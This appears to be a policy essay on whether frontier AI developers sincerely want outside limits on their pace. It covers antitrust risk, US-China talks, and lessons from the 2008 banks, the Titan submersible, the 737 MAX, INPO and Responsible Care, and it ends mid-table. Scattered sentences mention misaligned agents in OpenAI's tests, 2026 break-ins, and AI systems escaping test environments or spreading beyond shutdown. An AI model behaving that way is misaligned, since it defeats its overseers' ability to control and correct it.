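Critics argue that established companies make these requests to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative calls pacing AI development a plan for a cartel and argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, because only rich, established ones can afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public.

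The prospect of limits did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that outside limits protect developers, because the essay also contained commercial news. Several software companies' shares fell the same day after investors read that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

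A company might also ask for a mild federal law to avoid stricter state ones, since a federal law can prevent states from making their own rules on the same subject. This is called *preemption*. In June OpenAI proposed a national law in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the framework specified preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of it depended on (*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)).

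Amodei replied to the charge of protectionism over the summer. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported his statement that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies. In a post archived by The Code, he pointed to size thresholds that exempt small companies from such laws, such as the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. He added that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would help challengers because it would restrain only the very best models.

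Whether he is right depends on how the rule is written. Suppose one developer is 90 days ahead of another, and a law makes developers wait 75 days before using a new model to build its successor. If each wait delays the next model by its full length and the law applies to both companies, the leader is still 90 days ahead after one generation. If the law applies only to models that advance the frontier, the follower doesn't wait and the lead shrinks to 15 days. A fixed cap on capability, such as Pachocki's, would be even harder on the leader, since everyone else could catch up while it was held at the cap. A wait that applies to both companies protects the leader's position, but a company seeking protection would be unlikely to propose either of the other two rules.

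### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Antitrust law gives developers another reason to ask the government for limits. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim the companies made an illegal deal to slow development, mainly on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they seek to represent paying customers across the country.

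The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes from the complaint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

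US antitrust law can prohibit an agreement between competitors even when they defend it as a safety measure. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's defence that cheap engineering endangers the public. It is less clear that the AI companies agreed to anything, since Musk's reply to Amodei was only three words long. Competitors do not break the law merely by acting alike.

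Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage developers from cooperating. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued in March that the mere perception of a risk of enforcement can deter cautious companies. A later Lawfare article calls a coordinated pause perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Antitrust law complicates the claim that red lines could enforce themselves, because even a self-enforcing agreement is an agreement between competitors. Developers in an assurance game need to reassure each other, and the law makes them wary of doing so. They can legally watch each other and adjust, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but making promises or sharing information about future plans is legally riskier. Asking for a law is safer, so some requests for outside limits may reflect legal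 advice as much as a wish for commitment or protection.

Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about steps that a company can take alone. But under Pachocki's common limits, competitors would promise not to build better products, which is close to what the plaintiffs describe unless a government sets or approves the limits.

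### Commitment or protection

The two motives can coexist, because a rule may restrain a company and also suit it. But a company that only wanted protection would have little reason to support penalties it could face itself, let outsiders check its work, or accept a limit on its current models. It would also have no reason to give up sales before a rule existed.

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House Accord |
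|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties that could bind the asker | Wants regulators able to block training, internal use and release | Asked for mandatory rules, with preemption the most developed part of its June plan | None |
| Outside verification | Embedded evaluators, with less access than promised | The same, and published perplexity scores | An outside auditor for each company, with no common test |
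| Limits that restrict current models | A 60–90-day wait would apply to its next major advance; other thresholds have no values | No first limit named | None |
| Conduct without a rule | Delayed training by at least six weeks and is trying a 14-day wait | Paused training twice and cancelled a release | Varies by company |

Anthropic's position on penalties is the best evidence for commitment. Amodei opposes broad preemption of state law and wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he also says a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Those terms would expose Anthropic to more penalties than it faces now. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It asks for mandatory national rules, but so would a company that wanted mild national rules to replace strict state ones.

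Both companies have done more on verification than they had to, but each still controls much of the arrangement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the regulator. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and Accenture presumably wants to keep that contract. The magazine also notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that either evaluator is biased, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's restraint would probably prefer an evaluator chosen by a government.

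The limits themselves are the weakest evidence of whether developers want to be bound, because the important numbers are missing. If Pachocki's first limit were 0.7, where he expects the next transformation to begin, OpenAI could still improve its score by about half as much as it has since GPT-3.5 before reaching it. A limit at OpenAI's current score would be a much stronger sign that the company wanted to be bound.

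It is easy to misread how developers behave when no rule binds them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile news article, sets Amodei's appeal beside Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not slowed down, although Hassabis had supported pacing in September. But a developer that keeps racing while it asks for a limit on everyone is not a hypocrite, any more than a player who wants compulsory helmets but plays without one in the meantime. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait while asking for a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Continued racing is therefore consistent with both sincere and insincere appeals, while restraint that costs money is evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example, as are the pauses at both companies after the summer's incidents.

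So far, Anthropic's record fits commitment fairly well, and OpenAI's is mixed. The accord looks more like an effort to avoid binding rules, though one of its signatories has since asked for far more. All of this evidence comes from a period when developers risked little by asking for limits, because Trump opposed broad restrictions and Congress had no prospect of passing them over his objection. When California considered SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers, large parts of the technology industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and The Straits Times expects renewed efforts to write safety rules. The companies' lobbying on an actual bill with thresholds and penalties will be better evidence than their essays.

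### Rivals that a national law cannot reach

An American law would hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to the same limits, but Chinese developers could carry on. As a group, the American companies would then be in the same position as a single developer that observes a limit its rivals ignore. Diario TI reports that Amodei would pair rules at home with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. These measures are meant to slow Chinese developers without their agreement. They could make a slower pace feasible for American companies, but they also give China a reason to regard pacing as containment, which is how the Global Times described it in September.

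Amodei has ranked the agreements he thinks are possible with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that even accepting the speed limit would mean giving up "relatively little strategic advantage", and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent.

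His ranking supports part of the critics' dilemma. States agree most easily on the red lines they would gain least by crossing, and least easily on limits to self-improvement, where the reward is greatest. But an easy agreement can be useful if it changes what developers must do. For example, a ban on help with biological weapons could require safeguards that careless companies would otherwise skip.

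The two governments' actual agreements are more limited. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The two leaders' understanding that month on military decisions does not cover the pace of development, and neither government has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

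The incident channel could still be useful under a later agreement, because a prompt, believable explanation could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for a deliberate breach of a red line. Without verification, though, each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's explanation.

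## Industries that failed to avoid their own disasters

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so the industry's record cannot show whether fear of one is enough to prevent it. In other industries, disasters have ruined or killed the people in charge, and investigators have since examined their emails, pay and test results. American banks before 2008, the company that ran the Titan submersible, and Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX all had strong reasons to avoid the disasters that followed.

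### Banks before 2008

In the early 2000s, US lenders sold many of their mortgages to investment banks, which pooled them and sold investors securities backed by the repayments. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost much of their value. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, had expected banks to protect themselves. He told a congressional committee in October 2008 that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief" (*Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*). Under questioning, he admitted to a "mistake" and said he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, according to CBS News' *Greenspan*.

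Greenspan offered two explanations in his testimony. Many firms thought they could sell mortgage securities so quickly that their own capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the quality of what they sold. The industry's risk models also relied mostly on data from the previous two decades, which had been unusually good. To fix the first problem, he proposed requiring every firm to keep a meaningful part of the securities it issued. But a bank that had passed on all the risk would not have collapsed, and some banks had kept a great deal of it and thought it was safe.

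Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times in mid-2007 that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". According to CNNMoney, he lost his job within months, after $11 billion in new write-downs, and the US government ended up owning a third of the bank.

Prince later explained the remark to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts (The Independent, *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*). By his account, Citigroup's bankers would have left for its rivals if it alone had held back. He also said that he had asked regulators to restrain all the banks at once. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) doubts this. If the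 claim is true, Prince was in the position of Schelling's hockey players, who would wear helmets only if everyone had to.

Prince's remark was about loans for corporate buyouts, not mortgages, though people often quote it as proof that bankers saw the crisis coming. He did not know how much mortgage risk his own investment bankers had taken on. According to HousingWire, he told the Commission that even if someone had mentioned $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it would not have caught his attention.

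Other people at Citigroup had noticed problems with its mortgages. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010) describes the warnings Bowen gave as a manager in consumer lending. From 2006 he objected to many of the bank's purchases of mortgage pools. On 3 November 2007, the day before Prince resigned, he emailed Robert Rubin, a senior figure on the board, and three other executives about losses the bank might not have recognised, and asked for an investigation by people from outside his division.

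Citigroup also had the kind of internal controls that AI companies are asked to have under the White House Accord. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that almost the first thing he did as chief executive, in 2003, was to make the risk department independent of the businesses it monitored. The chief risk officer reported directly to Prince, and the officer's pay did not depend on any business unit's profits. This removed one motive for overlooking danger, but it did not help the department measure a danger that was close to zero according to the credit ratings.

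### Badly paid incentives or wrong beliefs

Charles Prince, Citigroup's former chief executive, said in 2010 that he was sorry his management team "could not see" the market collapse ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*. Economists have tested whether bankers failed to see the danger or had been paid to ignore it. The answer matters for AI because better evidence might correct a developer's mistaken belief about a risk, but would not deter a developer who profits from taking it.

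Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, examined the pay of the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman. Many commentators had argued that these executives lost their fortunes along with their banks, so they could not have taken the risks knowingly. Bebchuk and his co-authors used company filings to add up what the executives had taken out in cash from 2000 to 2008. The figures are in 2009 dollars, except for the paper losses:

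| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, top five | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, top five | $1.1 billion | $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Chief executive's paper loss from the 2007 peak | Over $900 million | $931 million |

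Both teams therefore took out far more than their holdings had been worth at the start, even though the shares they still held at the end lost all or nearly all their value. Neither bank reclaimed any bonuses. Both banks had made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, but the boom lasted longer than that.

Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. But they argue that executives can profit from risking a collapse without foreseeing it. In a hypothetical example, a strategy earns an executive an extra $30 million a year in cash but carries a 5% yearly chance of wiping out shares worth $400 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the executive gains on average, and the strategy runs for an average of 20 years before it fails. When it does fail, the executive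 loses so much that the strategy looks like an honest mistake.

The cash totals do not prove that the executives gained from taking risks. That would require knowing what they would have earned by running safer banks, and they would certainly have been much richer if their banks had survived.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 banks. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 as the dollars the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse in the crisis, although they should have done better if a large personal stake made executives careful. An increase of one standard deviation in the stake, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Neither large cash bonuses nor stock options predicted worse results.

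The chief executives also did little to protect themselves. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged against a fall. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives probably took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

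Another possible explanation for the same result is that a bank's shareholders receive all the profit from a risky strategy but can lose only what they invested, while creditors, the deposit insurer and taxpayers bear the remaining losses. A chief executive who faithfully served shareholders could therefore run a more dangerous bank than one who didn't. Giving the chief executive a larger stake in the company does not close this gap between private and social losses.

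Pay and share sales are indirect evidence of what bankers believed, because their jobs influenced both. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, avoided this problem by looking at the houses that bankers bought for themselves. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of an early 2006 securitisation conference, including many from the firms most associated with the crisis. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, using public records to trace the homes that each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

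From 2004 to 2006, the managers neither sold houses nor avoided buying more, as they should have if they knew that a crash was coming. In 2005, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and existing second homes, the difference from the analysts is statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers is not. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than in New York.

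The managers also lost money by trading. Measured against keeping the homes each group had owned in 2000, the managers' trades did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who issued and sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that the sellers knew their products were bad.

Rising pay might explain some of the purchases, since the managers' average income at purchase was 37% higher during the boom than in the years before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. But Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, as they would have if they had expected the good years to end. The records do not show whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways. The purchases are also evidence of what the managers believed about the housing market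 in general, not about the riskiest mortgages, which went to much poorer borrowers.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) observe that regulators' efforts to reform bankers' pay assumed that pay had caused excessive risk-taking. The studies disagree about that assumption, but less than their conclusions suggest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz count what executives lost after 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues count what they had taken out since 2000. Neither group thinks executives foresaw the collapse. They disagree about whether the losses show that the pay system was not to blame. Bebchuk and colleagues have the better argument, because a gamble that ends in ruinous losses can still have been attractive when it was made.

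The house purchases are the best evidence that many people in the business were sincerely wrong, but they do not show why. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so pay may have contributed to the crisis partly by making bankers too optimistic. A manager whose bonus depends on issuing securities has little reason to look for evidence that house prices will fall, and may then buy a second home in the sincere belief that they won't.

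### The Titan submersible

Bankers who misjudged the risk lost money but most remained rich, whereas Stockton Rush, who founded and ran OceanGate, was killed. His company charged customers up to $250,000 to visit the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023, Rush was piloting the Titan when it imploded on its way down, killing all five people aboard.

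The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the Titan submersible disaster was preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising safety concerns. In 2018, OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he wrote a report on the Titan's defects. The same year, more than three dozen specialists signed a letter warning that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

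OceanGate also had physical evidence of a problem with the submersible. After a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors on the hull recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure. The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had begun to separate. OceanGate had promoted these sensors as a safety system but did not properly investigate the readings. It continued diving, then left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter.

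Submersible builders usually have an independent organisation inspect the design and construction, a process called classing. OceanGate declined, and argued publicly in 2019 that bringing outsiders up to date on every innovation would slow it down. It called its paying customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels. According to the Coast Guard report, the company also used exemptions meant for scientific research, as well as intimidation, to escape scrutiny.

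The company was short of money by 2023, so commercial pressure played some part. But no bonus could have compensated Rush for his death, and he evidently did not expect to die. He was wrong about the hull, and he had dismissed or ignored the people who might have corrected him. His presence aboard showed only that he believed the vessel was safe, though his customers could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the vessel was safe.

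Rush risked his own life in the Titan, which counts against the argument that AI developers will be careful because they would face the same catastrophe as everyone else. Sharing the risk makes their confidence sincere, but they can still be wrong. The threat of a penalty after an accident would not have changed Rush's mind either, because he already risked death. A rule requiring independent engineers to approve the hull before the Titan could dive might have saved him.

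### The Boeing 737 MAX

No one at Boeing had the control that Rush had, and the company employed thousands of experienced engineers. Yet two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The fullest account of the pressures behind the 737 MAX's design is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published by its Democratic staff in September 2020. It begins with competition from Airbus, which announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010 and won an order the following summer from American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer. Boeing put aside plans for an all-new aircraft and fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed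 how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added the MCAS flight-control software to compensate.

Boeing had told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need the training. Anything that drew regulators' attention to MCAS could have led them to require it. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

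The committee found that Boeing had evidence of the danger years before the first crash. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the test.

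The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the checking. US law allows the agency to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they act for the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries, also reported signs of such pressure and found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly.

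After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, reasoning that pilots who knew about the fault could handle it. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia three months later.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first 737 MAX crash, including a wrongly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Competition was not the only cause, but it helps explain why Boeing left so little margin for such ordinary failures.

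The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than another year of design work would have. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million. Different people decided to use one sensor, to make MCAS more powerful, to leave it out of the pilots' manual and to keep the 2012 test within the company. Each decision saved a little time or money, and only someone who knew about all of them could have seen the whole danger. Nobody at Boeing had weighed the risk of a crash against the schedule and chosen the schedule. A company's interest in survival protects it only if somebody inside both sees the threat and has the authority to act.

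### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble these companies in several ways. They compete for researchers as well as customers, so a laboratory that slows down alone risks losing staff, just as Prince said Citigroup would have lost staff. Responsibility is also spread across teams. Before the attack on Hugging Face, different teams at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem.

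Disasters in all these industries are rare enough to make a dangerous practice look safe. If a practice carries a 2% chance of disaster each year, a company that follows it has about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Its managers would then have a decade of apparent proof that the practice is safe. The banks' risk models were similarly backed by good years, and the Titan had survived dozens of dives.

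AI developers could also have the same pay problem as the banks. Executives and staff who own shares in a developer may be able to sell them long before anyone knows how dangerous the company's models are. Making them wait longer to sell would help only if the danger became clear before the wait ended.

AI differs from these industries in the scale of the possible harm. Taxpayers could rescue Citigroup with $45 billion, and passengers could fly on other aircraft. An AI system that helped cause a global pandemic, or that nobody could shut down, might do damage that no institution could repair. This greater danger gives the leaders of AI developers more personal reason to be careful than bankers had, but no more than Rush had.

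Industries can also learn from a first failure if they survive it. Regulators grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, while Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In late 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification. The lesson was incomplete, and in January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. But regulators could ground every MAX, whereas nobody could shut down every copy of an AI system that had spread to unknown computers. The first serious failure involving self-replication might therefore leave no chance to apply what was learned. This makes the break-ins of 2026 valuable as early warnings, provided developers take them more seriously than OceanGate took the bang in 2022.

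AI is unusual in that several of its leading developers say publicly that it could kill everyone. Boeing's managers did not tell passengers that the MAX might crash, and Rush insisted that the Titan was safe. If ignorance was the main cause of the banking crisis, as the securitisation managers' house purchases suggest, the AI developers' warnings are a reason for hope, because a developer that expects danger should look for it harder than those managers did.

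Prince's case is less encouraging. He said publicly that the lending boom would end badly and claimed to have asked regulators to restrain everyone, but he kept lending because his rivals did. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also issued warnings, asked for common limits and continued to build, though unlike Prince they have sometimes paused. A company that fears disaster in general may also fail to recognise a particular danger. Securities brought Citigroup down, not the loans that had worried Prince, and OpenAI had studied misaligned agents for years before it missed the signs in its own tests.

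### The disasters that did not happen

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so there is no comparable record of industries whose leaders were frightened into preventing one. These failures can therefore show how self-interest fails to prevent disasters, but not how often. Of the banking studies, Fahlenbrach and Stulz's is the least affected by this problem, because 77 of its 95 banks survived to December 2008. Bebchuk and colleagues chose their two banks because both had collapsed.

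Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record, and manufacturers' fear of crashes surely contributes to it. But aviation also has mandatory certification, independent accident investigators and pilots who can report mistakes without punishment, so its record cannot show what self-interest alone would achieve.

The submersible industry is a closer test, because the rules for dives in international waters left much to the operators. Will Kohnen, who chaired the professional committee behind the 2018 letter, said after the implosion that about ten vessels in the world could dive as deep as the Titanic, and that all but the Titan were independently certified. Self-interest, with some help from insurers and professional custom, had kept nearly every operator careful. That is a fairly good record for a danger confined to the people aboard. But if an AI system could escape and harm everyone,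 one careless developer in ten would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

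## Self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries

The submersible specialists who warned OceanGate in 2018 could not force the company to act on their warning. The American nuclear power and chemical industries each tried to solve that problem by setting up a safety programme for their members, after a disaster at one company had turned the public against the whole industry. Reactor operators inspected each other, and a federal regulator could close a plant if its operator ignored the results. Chemical manufacturers agreed on a code, but they had no outside inspectors for more than a decade and expelled nobody for breaking it.

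### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody but frightened the country, and the companies that ran reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, describes its method in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Experts from each company inspect the other companies' plants, so the inspectors know what to look for.

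The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of INPO, describes the operators' position, since an accident at any plant could destroy public support for all of them. This shared danger does not by itself make anyone careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at one of five companies costs that company $10 billion and each of the other four $5 billion. A $400 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident at one company by three percentage points. The company would save an expected $300 million, so it will not pay for the precaution, even though the other four would save an expected $600 million between them. If all five took the precaution, each would be $500 million better off. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but each has a strong reason to want somebody to police the rest.

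The Price-Anderson Act strengthens that reason by making US reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and despises the federal regulator, writes that operators realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring each other. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that insurance would be nearly impossible to get without it.

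INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses Rees's phrase for the NRC's role, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

### How much credit INPO deserves

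Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because severe accidents were already rare. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* quotes an NRC commissioner saying in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that estimate was right and plants became no safer, they still had about a 24% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Counts of smaller failures, such as emergency shutdowns, would measure safety better, but even a large fall could have several causes.

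INPO's effect is especially hard to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a self-regulation programme at the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, though POGO accused it of requiring too little and leaving the industry to regulate itself. If POGO was right, INPO deserves more of the credit for the industry's good record and the NRC deserves less.

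INPO membership did not prevent serious lapses. In 1996, all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were on the NRC's watch list, and the agency was receiving about 50 allegations a year from the plant, where employees who raised safety concerns had complained of harassment. Rees, who studied INPO closely, judged it highly successful, and the accident record is consistent with that view, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

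### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

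Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

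King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the emissions that companies must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency to track 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

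Members were already dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement disappears in a stricter test that looks only at how firms changed after joining or leaving, but few firms did either, so that test could easily have missed an effect. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before.

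Because firms chose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members could be misleading. A company that found pollution hard to reduce might have joined to get help or deflect criticism. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, if local pressure on a New Jersey plant led Dow Chemical to join, Dow's Louisiana plant also became a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership changed a plant's air pollution, relative to its size, by between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Their published estimate, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, was a 15.1% rise. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version suggests much benefit.

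### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, their slides on this research, defines a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital.

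This is probably because companies suffer more of the harm from accidents than from legal emissions. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant and kill its staff, whereas legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. King and Lenox noted that an industry programme can spread good practice when the practice also benefits the company adopting it. A code without penalties may therefore help companies do what they already want to do. For AI, this suggests that developers could learn a lot from each other about keeping agents inside a test environment, since escapes hurt them too. The same kind of code would do less to prevent harm from open weights or surveillance, which falls on others.

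From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. One possible reason is that a certifier can only check what the code requires. If the code requires a waste programme but sets no target, a company with a useless programme can still pass.

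The White House Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors face a similar limit, because they will largely check controls that each company designed for itself.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme, may have done more to protect the industry's reputation than to protect the people living near its plants. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and that this harm shrank once the programme was in place. King and Lenox explain that reputation can be a poor motive because a chemical company that pollutes loses only if people blame it, whereas a fisherman who overfishes loses the fish. A trade association can therefore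 protect the company by changing public opinion. Companies also have less reason to police each other once an accident at one no longer does much harm to the rest.

### Frontier AI beside the two industries

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They cautioned that Responsible Care was a single case, and the two industries differed in several ways at once:

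| Condition | US nuclear power | US chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
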